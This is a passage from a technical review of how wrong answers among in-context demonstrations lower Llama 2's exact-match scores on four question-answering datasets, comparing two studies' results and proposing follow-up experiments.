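With e = 6%, this comes to 37.6%. The clean pool already contains 6% noise, so the experiment labeled 40% measures the effect of about 32 points of extra noise.

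Undetected correct answers also distort the comparison between relevant and irrelevant noise. Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of added false answers lowers exact match by half a point, whatever kind of falsehood it is. Irrelevant noise at 40% would then lower exact match by 20 points. Relevant noise at the same rate would lower it by only 17 if 15% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, so plausible mistakes would look less harmful than irrelevant ones even though the two were equally harmful. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant noise did more harm, and undetected correct answers could explain some of the gap. An audit of GPT-4's answers would show how much.

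### Simulated errors and real ones

Even a carefully checked false answer may differ from the mistakes that annotators make. GPT-4 was instructed to write wrong answers for the relevant noise, so it may have avoided a correct answer it could have given. When a model errs while trying to answer correctly, it writes the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. That error is likely to be closer to the truth and may be more likely to mislead another model. Many human errors in these datasets are also subtler than "tissues". For example, an annotator might mark a passage that doesn't quite answer the question, or read an ambiguous question in an unintended way.

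Real errors may also be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks that tissues are the smallest unit of an organ may give the same wrong answer to several biology questions, and TopK selection could put them all in one prompt. Independent corruption rarely produces this, because it chooses each wrong answer separately. Consistent errors might well mislead the model more, in which case simulated noise would understate the damage.

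Classification studies also simplify real errors. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Kang and colleagues, uses a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech as motivation, where annotators' subjective judgments and ambiguous labels lead to errors. The experiments, however, replace each label in a fixed share of the pool with any of the others with equal probability. One of the datasets rates film reviews as "terrible", "bad", "OK", "good" or "great". A "great" review therefore becomes "terrible" as often as "good", though real annotators surely confuse neighbouring ratings more often than distant ones.

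*Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) provides some evidence on unplanned errors by examining demonstrations written by a model. The errors included faulty questions, miscalculations and failures to extract the final answer from the model's text. The researchers inspected 40 cases in which the model went on to solve the test problem correctly. Only two of these cases had more than two demonstrations with both fundamentally flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

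That figure covers only successes, so it can't show how much the errors hurt. Badly flawed demonstrations would seem to do little harm if they were equally rare among the failures. If they were common there, they might be an important cause of failure, but hard problems could also lead to both bad demonstrations and wrong answers. The test problems required worked reasoning, so the result may not carry over to short factual questions.

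A more direct test would collect unintentional mistakes on the question-answering datasets. A small model would answer every question in the pool without demonstrations, and the checks above would identify its false answers. The experimenter would then build three versions of each prompt from those questions, one with correct answers, one with the small model's mistakes, and one with false answers that a stronger model wrote on purpose. All three versions need the same questions because the small model fails mostly on hard ones, which might make worse demonstrations even with correct answers. The two sets of false answers should also match in length. Any remaining difference in results between the last two versions would show how well deliberate errors substitute for unintentional ones.

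Natural Questions already contains human errors, which allow a similar test. If about 6% of a pool of 20,000 question-answer pairs is faulty, that gives about 1,200 faulty pairs, enough to fill many prompts. An annotator would have to find them and write correct answers. The experimenter could then run each prompt twice, first with the original answers and then with the corrected ones.

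## Setting the number of demonstrations and how they are selected

Prompts built from the same corrupted pool can differ greatly because the experimenter chooses the number of demonstrations (K), the selection method and the order. These choices determine how many wrong answers a prompt contains and where they appear.

### Noise in the pool and noise in the prompt

If the experimenter corrupts each pair in the pool independently with probability p, the number of wrong demonstrations in a prompt follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly m wrong demonstrations among K is

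$$P(m)=\binom{K}{m}p^m(1-p)^{K-m}$$

At a noise ratio of 60%, the three values of K that Gao and colleagues tested give these mixtures:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Some correct, some wrong | 48% | 84% | 98% |
| All wrong | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |

The average share of wrong answers is 60% in every column. But with two demonstrations, about half of the prompts have only correct or only wrong answers, while with eight, almost every prompt has both. Raising K at a constant noise ratio therefore changes how often prompts combine correct and wrong answers, as well as how long the prompts are.

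An experiment can also fix the number of wrong demonstrations in every prompt, instead of sampling demonstrations from a pool with a given noise ratio. In Min and colleagues' design, 75% correct labels with 16 demonstrations means 12 correct pairs and 4 wrong ones. Fixing the number makes it possible to measure how much each additional wrong demonstration lowers the score. Sampling by noise ratio is better suited to estimating the score to expect from a pool with a known share of errors.

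A simple formula connects the two designs. If $s_m$ is the average score of prompts with m wrong demonstrations, the score at noise ratio p is

$$S(p)=\sum_{m=0}^{K}P(m)\,s_m$$

Someone who has measured every $s_m$ can therefore calculate the score at any noise ratio. Going the other way is harder. At K = 4 there are five unknown values of $s_m$, and Gao and colleagues give each dataset's score at only four ratios (0%, 20%, 40% and 60%). At K = 2 there are only three unknowns, so the same four ratios allow a rough estimate. A least-squares fit to their scores with random selection and irrelevant noise gives the following EM scores:

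| Dataset | Both correct | One wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 67 | 56 | 7 |
| SQuAD | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| WebQuestions | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 12 | 5 | 0 |

These figures are estimates. The last column is the least certain because it is extrapolated beyond 60% noise, and its SciQ figure could be off by about ten points. Wrong answers still seem to affect the two kinds of question answering differently. On WebQuestions and Natural Questions, one wrong answer out of two removes about half of the score. On SciQ and SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage, one wrong answer removes less than a fifth of the score, but two remove most of it. One correct demonstration may be enough to keep the model taking its answers from the passage.

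A new experiment can measure these values directly. With four demonstrations (K = 4), there are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so running every pattern on 1,000 test questions takes 16,000 short outputs. With K = 8 there are 256 patterns, and it makes more sense to test a few random patterns for each number of wrong demonstrations.

### Position and order

The damage from a wrong answer can depend on its position among the demonstrations. *From Compression to Expression* (2025), a study of how models represent a task internally, found that corrupting later demonstrations lowered performance more than corrupting earlier ones. Correct demonstrations placed after an early mistake partly made up for it.

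Order can also matter when every demonstration is correct. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) put examples of two simple tasks in the same prompt as examples of a task that combines them. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B varied drastically with the position of the combined task's examples. By contrast, *D.Va* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing demonstrations, compared ascending, descending and random order on two Llama 3 models and found that average scores differed by less than one point.

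Reordering demonstrations can change a model's response to individual prompts even when the average stays the same. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that rearranging twelve demonstrations left the average strength of the models' preference for an answer unchanged. The models' attention favoured demonstrations near the end, but other components counteracted this. In individual prompts, relevant demonstrations had a stronger effect when they were close to the test question. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders of the same demonstrations and found that accuracy varied little on classification tasks, but varied more on reasoning tasks as K grew.

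None of these studies measured the effect of position on the four question-answering datasets, so an experimenter should assume that it could be large. Corrupting each demonstration independently makes every position equally likely to hold a wrong answer. If the number of wrong answers is fixed, the experimenter has to choose their positions at random, because always corrupting the first two demonstrations would measure only the effect of early mistakes.

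Researchers who use TopK selection commonly put the most similar demonstration last, next to the test question. Gao and colleagues did so in the prompts that their filter had repaired, though the filter still helped when they left this step out. With this order, if a wrong answer in the last position does unusual damage, the cause could be its position or its question's similarity to the test question. Shuffling the demonstrations separates the two, as long as the experimenter records each one's similarity rank and position.

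*Order Matters* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of order from the effect of selection. For text-generation tasks, the researchers first sort each set of demonstrations alphabetically to give it a default order. They measure sensitivity to order by rearranging one set in several ways, and sensitivity to selection by changing the set while applying the same rearrangement to each default order. In a noise experiment, demonstrations should be sorted by their questions alone, so that replacing an answer doesn't change the order. Four rotations of a four-demonstration prompt put each demonstration in each position once, and the clean and noisy versions should use the same rotations.

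### Whether more demonstrations do more harm

Gao and colleagues do not state K for their main table of results, but it must be 4. They tested 2, 4 and 8, and they give separate tables for 2 and 8 with different scores. The three tables together show how K affects the score. With random selection, the EM scores at K = 2, 4 and 8 are:

| Dataset | Clean | 60% irrelevant noise | 60% relevant noise |
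|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 66.48, 68.15, 68.70 | 40.36, 28.21, 12.30 | 56.89, 49.54, 37.18 |
| SQuAD | 45.07, 56.50, 58.70 | 27.60, 26.20, 11.03 | 35.63, 42.03, 35.90 |
| WebQuestions | 16.06, 20.37, 22.70 | 6.65, 4.83, 3.22 | 11.74, 13.50, 13.52 |
| Natural Questions | 11.70, 14.51, 16.25 | 4.57, 4.23, 3.17 | 5.80, 6.40, 6.17 |

The damage is clearest on SciQ with irrelevant noise, where going from two demonstrations to eight lowers the score by 28 points but slightly raises the clean score. The loss of entirely clean prompts can explain at most 11 of those points, since they make up only 16% of the prompts at K = 2 and would score about 67. Entirely wrong prompts also become much rarer, which should raise the score. Mixed prompts must therefore score much lower at K = 8 than at K = 2, so a few correct demonstrations do not protect the model when several others are wrong.

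Gao and colleagues conclude that under noise the results with K = 8 are "basically lower" than those with K = 2. This holds for irrelevant noise at 60%, where scores fall on all four datasets, and at 40%. With relevant noise at 60%, however, the score clearly falls only on SciQ. It rises by nearly two points on WebQuestions, and on Natural Questions and SQuAD it is about the same at K = 8 as at K = 2.

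At a noise ratio of 20%, extra demonstrations usually help. Going from two to eight demonstrations raises the score on SQuAD, WebQuestions and Natural Questions with either kind of noise, and lowers it only on SciQ. On SQuAD with relevant noise, for example, EM rises from 43.3 to 54.4.

A plausible explanation is that an extra demonstration can both help and hurt. SciQ's clean score barely depends on K, so extra demonstrations there can help little and mostly do harm. On the other three datasets, correct demonstrations keep helping beyond the second, which can offset the harm from wrong ones if the errors are plausible or few.

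At 60% noise, retention falls as K rises in all eight combinations of dataset and noise type. On WebQuestions with relevant noise, it drops from 73% to 66% to 60%, even though the noisy score rises. Cleaning the pool therefore brings a larger gain at K = 8. If the pool can't be cleaned, the noisy scores are the relevant measure, and on WebQuestions with plausible errors they give no reason to use fewer than eight demonstrations.

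Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, also found that the effect of adding demonstrations depends on the amount of noise. They gave GPT-3.5 worked additions in base 9 and inserted false steps into the reasoning, but left the final answers correct. With few false steps, accuracy rose from 17.5% with one demonstration to 25.6% with five. With many false steps, it fell over the same increase from 11.3% to 5.7%, below the 7.2% the model scored without demonstrations.

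The effect of wrong demonstrations may also depend on whether they are consistent with each other. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) used the older model GPT-J to compare classification prompts whose labels were all correct with prompts whose labels were all wrong. On most datasets, the performance gap widened as K grew. A mixture of correct and wrong labels could not have caused this, because no prompt contained both. Each wrong-label prompt always gave the same class the same wrong label, so additional demonstrations could repeat the same mistake. When Min and colleagues used random labels, which are not consistent with each other and are sometimes correct, the average performance loss stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points regardless of K.

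Wrong answers to unrelated questions rarely have a fact in common, but irrelevant answers taken from one other task could have the same format. That shared format might be why irrelevant noise does so much more damage at K = 8.

Comparisons across K should use nested sets, in which the two demonstrations at K = 2 are also among the four at K = 4 and the eight at K = 8. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from which demonstrations are in the prompt. TopK selection produces nested sets automatically, but each added demonstration is less similar to the test question, so average similarity changes along with K. Random selection avoids this. These results at K = 2 to 8 are a poor guide to prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

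### Whether noise cancels the benefit of better selection

With a clean pool and K = 4, TopK selection scores 9.8 points more than random selection on WebQuestions (30.16 against 20.37) and 5.7 points more on Natural Questions. Gao and colleagues write that noise leaves the advantages of TopK and DPP selection "neutralized", but when TopK's lead on WebQuestions falls to 3.2 points with 60% irrelevant noise (8.00 against 4.83), it is still about three times its standard error from sampling questions. With 60% relevant noise, the lead is 5.4 points.

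TopK's absolute lead shrinks partly because all the scores are lower. It scores 48% higher than random selection on the clean pool and 66% higher at 60% irrelevant noise, so its relative lead grows. On Natural Questions, the relative lead stays at about 40%.

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with noise ratios up to 80%. They never state K, and their clean TopK score on WebQuestions, 44.11, is much higher than the other study's, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Still, the lead over random selection also shrinks gradually in their results. The last column of the table shows what the lead would be if it shrank in proportion to the share of correct answers in the pool.

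| Noise ratio | TopK's lead, irrelevant noise | TopK's lead, relevant noise | Proportional lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 17.0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 40% | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 60% | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The match is very close, as we would expect if a similar demonstration helps only when its answer is correct and a wrong answer to a similar question does no more harm than a wrong answer to any other question. The scores from Gao and colleagues fit less well. With 40% irrelevant noise, the lead in their scores is 4.1 points, while proportional shrinkage predicts 5.9. With relevant noise, the lead is always somewhat larger than predicted.

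With a pool like WebQuestions, better selection can help as much as cleaning the pool. Gao and colleagues found that TopK selection scores 22.5 from a pool with 20% irrelevant noise and 22.8 from one with 40% relevant noise, while random selection from a clean pool scores only 20.4. At 60% irrelevant noise, TopK selection no longer comes close to making up for the errors.

The results differ on the two reading comprehension datasets, SciQ and SQuAD. With clean demonstrations, TopK leads random selection by only half a point in the results from Gao and colleagues, so noise has almost no advantage to cancel. Liang and colleagues found that TopK did worse than random selection on both datasets at every noise ratio above zero, with both kinds of noise. On SciQ with 60% relevant noise, TopK scored 58.5 and random selection scored 65.3. These comparisons all use the same test questions, so they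 aren't independent confirmations, but a gap of nearly seven points is hard to attribute to chance. A plausible wrong answer to a similar science question may mislead the model more than one to an unrelated question. However, Gao and colleagues found no such gap, with both methods scoring 49.5, so the effect needs another test.

Choosing varied demonstrations does not consistently protect against wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that DPP selection, which favors variety, performed between TopK and random selection on SciQ with relevant noise. On WebQuestions with relevant noise, Gao and colleagues found that DPP did slightly worse than TopK at every noise ratio.

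Noise can also reverse the advantage of selecting similar demonstrations. On GeoQuery, the dataset of database queries, TopK beats random selection by 16 BLEU points with clean demonstrations but falls 4 points behind it at 60% irrelevant noise. With relevant noise, TopK stays nearly 9 points ahead, so even on this dataset the effect depends on the kind of error.

Comparing selection methods also requires several independent draws of which pairs to corrupt. For TopK on Natural Questions, the spread over three runs grows from 0.10 points with the clean pool to 1.14 points at 20% irrelevant noise, and the increase must come mostly from which pairs received wrong answers. One false pair can be the nearest neighbour of many test questions and affect all of their prompts.

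To test whether similar questions make wrong answers more harmful, an experimenter could keep three correct demonstrations constant and vary only a fourth, placed at a random position. The fourth would use either the test question's nearest neighbour or a randomly chosen question, and each would be tested with a correct and a wrong answer. If the wrong answer lowers the score more for the nearest neighbour than for the random question, similarity makes the mistake worse. If the two drops are equal, TopK loses its lead under noise only because fewer of the similar demonstrations are correct.

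## How far scores fall on the four datasets

Selecting demonstrations at random gives the simplest baseline for measuring how much wrong answers lower scores, because chance alone decides which wrong answers reach a prompt. The table lists the exact match (EM) scores Gao and colleagues report for random selection, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and four demonstrations per prompt. Each score is an average over three runs.

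| Dataset | Clean | Irrelevant, 20% | Irrelevant, 40% | Irrelevant, 60% | Relevant, 20% | Relevant, 40% | Relevant, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.51 | 10.97 | 7.37 | 4.23 | 12.00 | 9.67 | 6.40 |
| WebQuestions | 20.37 | 15.18 | 10.39 | 4.83 | 18.29 | 15.92 | 13.50 |
| SQuAD | 56.50 | 50.00 | 39.10 | 26.20 | 53.90 | 49.17 | 42.03 |
| SciQ | 68.15 | 59.19 | 44.19 | 28.21 | 64.59 | 58.39 | 49.54 |

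Every increase in noise lowers every score, and irrelevant noise lowers them more than relevant noise at every ratio. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives the SciQ score of 28.21 as the Natural Questions score at 60% irrelevant noise.

### Points lost and share lost

The two reading comprehension datasets, SQuAD and SciQ, lose the most points, but the two open-domain datasets lose a larger share of their score. At a noise ratio of 60%:

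| Dataset | Points lost, irrelevant | Retention, irrelevant | Points lost, relevant | Retention, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.3 | 29% | 8.1 | 44% |
| WebQuestions | 15.5 | 24% | 6.9 | 66% |
| SQuAD | 30.3 | 46% | 14.5 | 74% |
| SciQ | 39.9 | 41% | 18.6 | 73% |

Under irrelevant noise, the model loses more than two thirds of its clean score on Natural Questions, even though it loses fewer points there than on any other dataset. It loses the most points on SciQ.

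With irrelevant noise, these retention figures have a standard error of about 3 to 5 points from the sampling of test questions. The gap between the open-domain and reading comprehension datasets is therefore probably real, but Natural Questions and WebQuestions could easily switch order with another set of questions. With relevant noise, only Natural Questions clearly differs from the other datasets. The 66% for WebQuestions has a standard error of about 6 points, so its difference from the 73% for SciQ could be due to chance.

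Relevant noise at 60% lowers scores as much as irrelevant noise at 46% on Natural Questions, 27% on WebQuestions, 35% on SQuAD and 33% on SciQ. We interpolated the irrelevant-noise percentages from the scores in the first table.

These figures imply that about 55% of GPT-4's supposedly wrong answers on WebQuestions and 42% on SQuAD would have to be correct to explain the whole difference. Rates that high are hard to believe, because GPT-4 wrote these answers to be false. Only an audit could rule out the 23% needed on Natural Questions.

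### The shape of the curves

The next table gives the points lost in each successive step of 20% noise.

| Dataset | Irrelevant: first, second, third step | Relevant: first, second, third step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.5, 3.6, 3.1 | 2.5, 2.3, 3.3 |
| WebQuestions | 5.2, 4.8, 5.6 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.4 |
| SQuAD | 6.5, 10.9, 12.9 | 2.6, 4.7, 7.1 |
| SciQ | 9.0, 15.0, 16.0 | 3.6, 6.2, 8.9 |

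On the open-domain datasets, the score falls in nearly a straight line. On the reading comprehension datasets, the drop gets steeper, and the third step lowers the score about twice as much as the first with irrelevant noise and about two and a half times as much with relevant noise.

If scores fell in proportion to the share of correct answers in the pool, retention would be 80%, 60% and 40% at the three noise ratios. With irrelevant noise, retention is lower than this on both open-domain datasets (76%, 51% and 29% on Natural Questions) and higher on both reading comprehension datasets (88%, 69% and 46% on SQuAD). With relevant noise, retention is higher than proportional on all four datasets.

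How much of a demonstration pool is worth cleaning depends on the dataset. On SciQ, reducing irrelevant noise from 60% to 40% recovers 16 points, while reducing it from 20% to zero recovers only 9. On WebQuestions, each step recovers about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues also tested noise ratios up to 90%, but for ratios from 60% upwards they report only the average over the four datasets. The table below gives these averages, along with averages for the lower ratios calculated from the scores in the first table.

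| Noise ratio | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 39.88 | 33.84 | 25.26 | 15.80 | 11.61 | 7.98 | 4.79 |
| Relevant | 39.88 | 37.20 | 33.29 | 27.87 | 24.67 | 22.51 | 20.15 |

With irrelevant noise, EM falls along a shallow S-shaped curve. The drop is steepest between 40% and 60% noise, where EM falls 4.7 points for every ten points of noise added. The curve flattens towards the end because the score is already low. At 90% noise, EM is 12% of the clean score.

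With 90% relevant noise, the model keeps half of its clean score. The remaining correct demonstrations can't account for all of that. All four answers are wrong in about 66% of prompts. Even if the other 34% scored as well as clean prompts, they would contribute only 13.7 of the 20.15 points, so prompts with only plausible wrong answers must score at least about 10 on average.

Seven noise ratios are also enough to estimate how the score depends on the number of wrong demonstrations in a prompt, using the binomial formula that connects the two. A fit to the averages gives roughly these EM scores:

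| Wrong answers among four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 40 | 35 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Relevant | 40 | 38 | 32 | 22 | 18 |

The estimates for prompts with some wrong answers could be off by several points, but the overall pattern is clear enough. One absurd answer among four lowers the average by about 5 points, and a second lowers it by about 15 more. Scores seem to fall only slightly with a single mistake and sharply when half or more of the answers are wrong. This pattern mostly describes SQuAD and SciQ, which supply 78% of the clean average. On the open-domain datasets, scores fall in a straight line, which suggests that a single mistake does relatively more harm there.

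Gao and colleagues chart the scores for noise ratios of 5%, 10% and 15% but don't print them. Based on the fitted values, 5% irrelevant noise should lower the four-dataset average by about one point and 10% by about two and a half, while 5% relevant noise should lower it by only half a point. The average has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling questions, so an experimenter who compares two separate scores could easily miss a loss of this size and conclude that the model tolerates 5% noise. A question-by-question comparison is more likely to detect it.

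### Noisy demonstrations against none

A low score with noisy demonstrations may still be better than the zero-shot score, which Gao and colleagues only plot for question answering. A reader who measures the zero-shot score can find the noise ratio at which demonstrations stop helping by interpolating between the four-dataset averages:

| Average zero-shot EM | Break-even, irrelevant noise | Break-even, relevant noise |
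|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | above 90% |
| 20 | 51% | about 90% |
| 30 | 29% | 52% |

The zero-shot values here are examples, not measurements. The break-even point depends heavily on them, and zero-shot EM depends on whether the instruction gets the model to answer briefly. The average also hides differences between datasets. At 60% irrelevant noise, a zero-shot EM of 5 would be higher than the EM with demonstrations on both Natural Questions and WebQuestions.

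The paper gives a zero-shot score for this kind of comparison only on the two code datasets, where BLEU averages 7.46. With four randomly selected demonstrations and 60% irrelevant noise, the average is 11.53, so the noisy demonstrations still help. With eight, it falls to 3.70, below the zero-shot score. With 60% relevant noise, the average stays above 26 with either four or eight demonstrations.

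### The scores in the partial repetition

Liang and colleagues ran the same four datasets with noise ratios up to 80%, and adopted the earlier study's procedure for making wrong answers. These are their scores with random selection and no filter, again averaged over three runs:

| Dataset and kind of noise | Clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, irrelevant | 14.00 | 12.07 | 9.20 | 6.87 | 3.67 |
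| Natural Questions, relevant | 14.00 | 12.13 | 11.87 | 10.60 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions, irrelevant | 22.64 | 17.97 | 11.84 | 7.72 | 3.65 |
| WebQuestions, relevant | 22.64 | 19.37 | 16.52 | 12.45 | 9.40 |
| SQuAD, irrelevant | 34.70 | 34.97 | 32.87 | 26.53 | 19.67 |
| SQuAD, relevant | 34.70 | 34.27 | 32.77 | 30.93 | 29.20 |
| SciQ, irrelevant | 74.83 | 68.74 | 56.84 | 39.83 | 20.29 |
| SciQ, relevant | 74.83 | 73.62 | 71.44 | 65.29 | 56.38 |

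The clean scores on Natural Questions and WebQuestions are close to the earlier ones. The SciQ score is 6.7 points higher, and the SQuAD score is 21.8 points lower.

The damage differs too. At 60% noise, the two studies give these retentions:

| Dataset | Irrelevant, Gao and colleagues | Irrelevant, Liang and colleagues | Relevant, Gao and colleagues | Relevant, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
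| Natural Questions | 29% | 49% | 44% | 76% |
| WebQuestions | 24% | 34% | 66% | 55% |
| SQuAD | 46% | 76% | 74% | 89% |
| SciQ | 41% | 53% | 73% | 87% |

The model retains more of its score in the later study in seven of the eight comparisons, all except WebQuestions with relevant noise. The later results also show that reading comprehension does not always lose more points. At 60% irrelevant noise, the score falls by 8.2 points on SQuAD and by 14.9 on WebQuestions.

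On SciQ with relevant noise at 60%, one study reports a score of 65.29 and the other 49.54. Part of that gap exists with clean demonstrations, but the drop from clean to noisy also differs, at 9.5 points in the first study and 18.6 in the second. The difference between the drops is more than twice its standard error, even if we treat all four scores as coming from separate sets of questions. The test sets are almost certainly the same apart from one question, so the real standard error is smaller and chance is an unlikely explanation.

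Liang and colleagues also ran a control that helps show how repeatable their scores are. It randomly deletes pairs from the pool, in a number that matches the noise ratio. This shrinks the pool but leaves the expected share of wrong answers unchanged, so with random selection it effectively repeats the unfiltered experiment. The two scores differ by less than 2.4 points in 31 of 32 cases. The exception is Natural Questions at 80% relevant noise, which scored 5.33 in the main experiment and 8.67 in the control. The sudden fall at the end of that curve may therefore be an unlucky result or an error, and is not good evidence of a threshold.

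### Why the two sets of scores disagree

The papers document some differences between the experiments and leave others to guesswork.

| Possible reason | What the papers report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or base model | Gao and colleagues name Llama-2-7B-Chat in their set-up and "Llama2-7B" elsewhere; Liang and colleagues name Llama-2-7B | Conjecture |
| Number of demonstrations | Gao and colleagues tested 2, 4 and 8; Liang and colleagues give no number | Conjecture |
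| Pool and test set | Half as large in the later study for Natural Questions; the same for the others, apart from one SciQ test question | Documented |
| Template | On SQuAD, the passage comes before the question in the earlier study and after it in the later one; the other templates match | Documented |
| Scoring and answer extraction | Gao and colleagues use EM; Liang and colleagues name no metric; neither paper explains how the software cuts the answer out of the output | Conjecture |
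| Wrong answers | Same procedure; the later paper does not state whether it reused the earlier answers or made new ones | Conjecture |

Pool size explains little, because it differs only on Natural Questions, where the clean scores are within half a point of each other. It should also have little effect when demonstrations are selected at random.

The number of demonstrations, K, may contribute to the disagreement between the two studies, but something else must differ as well. On SciQ with relevant noise, the drop is 9.6 points with two demonstrations in the earlier study and 9.5 points in the later one. But no single K fits the clean scores. The later WebQuestions score matches the earlier one for eight demonstrations, the later SQuAD score is about 10 points below the earlier one for two, and the later SciQ score is higher than any in the earlier study with two, four or eight.

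On SciQ, both studies use the same template and pool size, and the number of demonstrations hardly affects the clean score. The 6.7-point difference in clean scores therefore most likely comes from the model version, the scoring, or both. A chat model may add words around the answer, which lowers its EM score, while a base model may go on to write another question after answering, so its score depends on where the software cuts the output. Liang and colleagues call their model "Llama-2-7B", but it could be either version, because the earlier paper uses almost the same name for what appears to be the chat model.

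The change of template could explain why the gap is largest on SQuAD, since it affects only that dataset. It is hard to predict whether putting the question before the passage raises or lowers scores. A model that has already read the question may find the relevant part of the passage more easily, but a long passage then separates the question from the answer. Neither study tested both orders.

Stricter scoring could also lower the SQuAD score, but it can't be the only difference between the experiments. If it rejected a fixed share of otherwise acceptable answers, it would reduce the clean and noisy scores by the same factor. The clean score falls from 56.50 to 34.70, a factor of 0.61, so the score at 60% irrelevant noise should fall from 26.20 to about 16, but it is 26.53. Something in the later experiment makes the SQuAD score depend less on the demonstrations, whether they are right or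 wrong.

Liang and colleagues might get different wrong answers if they generated them again. A batch with more accidentally correct answers would make relevant noise less harmful, as it is on SciQ, but that would not explain why models also retain more of their score on SciQ under irrelevant noise.

A small experiment on SQuAD could test two of these possible explanations. Running 1,000 test questions on every combination of two model versions, two templates, and clean or 60% noisy demonstrations would take 8,000 short outputs. Saving the raw text of each output would let the experimenter try several extraction rules without running the model again.

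### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, 60% noise lowers the score on every dataset, whether the wrong answers are relevant or irrelevant, and irrelevant noise lowers it more. The later study has exceptions to this difference at lower ratios. The two kinds of noise give almost the same score on Natural Questions at 20% and on SQuAD at 40%, and irrelevant noise gives a slightly higher score on SQuAD at 20%.

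The gap between the two kinds of noise is also similar in the two studies. In the later study, 60% relevant noise lowers scores as much as 26% to 46% irrelevant noise, depending on the dataset. In the earlier study, the range is 27% to 46%. The figures for individual datasets differ between the studies, though, so these ranges work better as a rough rule than as a prediction for any one dataset.

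For either kind of noise at 60%, both open-domain datasets retain a smaller share of their score than both reading comprehension datasets. The bend in the irrelevant-noise curve also recurs. On SciQ the later study has successive losses of 6.1, 11.9, 17.0 and 19.5 points, while on WebQuestions the losses stay between 4 and 6 points throughout. The noise ratio at which irrelevant noise removes half of the clean score, found by interpolation, summarises both patterns:

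| Dataset | Gao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 59% |
| WebQuestions | 41% | 43% |
| SciQ | 53% | 62% |
| SQuAD | 57% | above 80% |

Relevant noise is less likely to halve the model's score. In the earlier study, the model loses half of its score by a noise ratio of 60% only on Natural Questions. In the later study, at a noise ratio of 80%, it keeps 75% of its clean score on SciQ and 84% on SQuAD.

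At 20% noise, which is closer to what careless annotation might produce, the losses are moderate. Across both studies, the model retains 83% to 99% of its clean score with relevant noise and 75% to 100% with irrelevant noise.

This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent experiments would provide. Both teams used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and built on the same software, OpenICL. The matching dataset sizes suggest that they also used the same test questions. A quirk in any of these could therefore affect both sets of results.

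## Finding out why the score falls

Exact match scores an answer as zero whether the model repeated a wrong answer from the prompt, answered a "when" question with an object, or named the wrong year. These failures probably need different remedies, so the size of the drop has limited use until someone reads the wrong outputs.

### Four ways a wrong demonstration could do harm

The score might fall because the model copies answers from the demonstrations. In the organ example, Llama 2 answered the test question with "Earth" or "tissues" when the demonstration contained that word. Gao and colleagues comment that the model "tends to learn the label of the demonstration". Their table illustrates copying but doesn't show how often it happens, because it contains only three outputs for one question.

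The model might also copy the type or format of a wrong answer without repeating its words. For example, if a demonstration answers a date question with "Crude Oil", the model might answer another date question with a noun.

Alternatively, the model might learn a false rule. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks for the USA. Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so either Washington or New York could follow. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul favours the largest city. If the user wanted capitals, those two answers are wrong in the same way, so they teach the model to name the largest city instead.

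One theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs candidate tasks by how well they explain the demonstrations D. For the two rules here,

$$\frac{P(\text{capital}\mid D)}{P(\text{largest}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{capital})}{P(\text{largest})}\prod_{i}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{capital})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{largest})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out 99% sure that the rule is "capital", and that an answer like "Sydney" is 19 times as probable if the rule is "largest city". One such answer lowers the model's confidence in "capital" to 84%, and a second lowers it to 22%. The scores estimated from Gao's averages follow a similar pattern, falling slightly with one irrelevant answer among four and much more with a second. There, the model might be losing confidence in the rule "take the answer from the passage", but other mechanisms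 could produce the same curve.

Lastly, wrong demonstrations could lower the probability of a correct answer that the model learned in training, so that another answer becomes more probable even if no demonstration suggests it. This seems most likely on open-domain questions, where the correct answer may start out only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

### Recognising a task and learning one

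Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two uses that a model can make of demonstrations. In task recognition, the model works out from the demonstrations which familiar task it faces, then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and outputs from the pairs themselves. If only recognition is at work, it makes no difference which answer belongs to which question:

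$$p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

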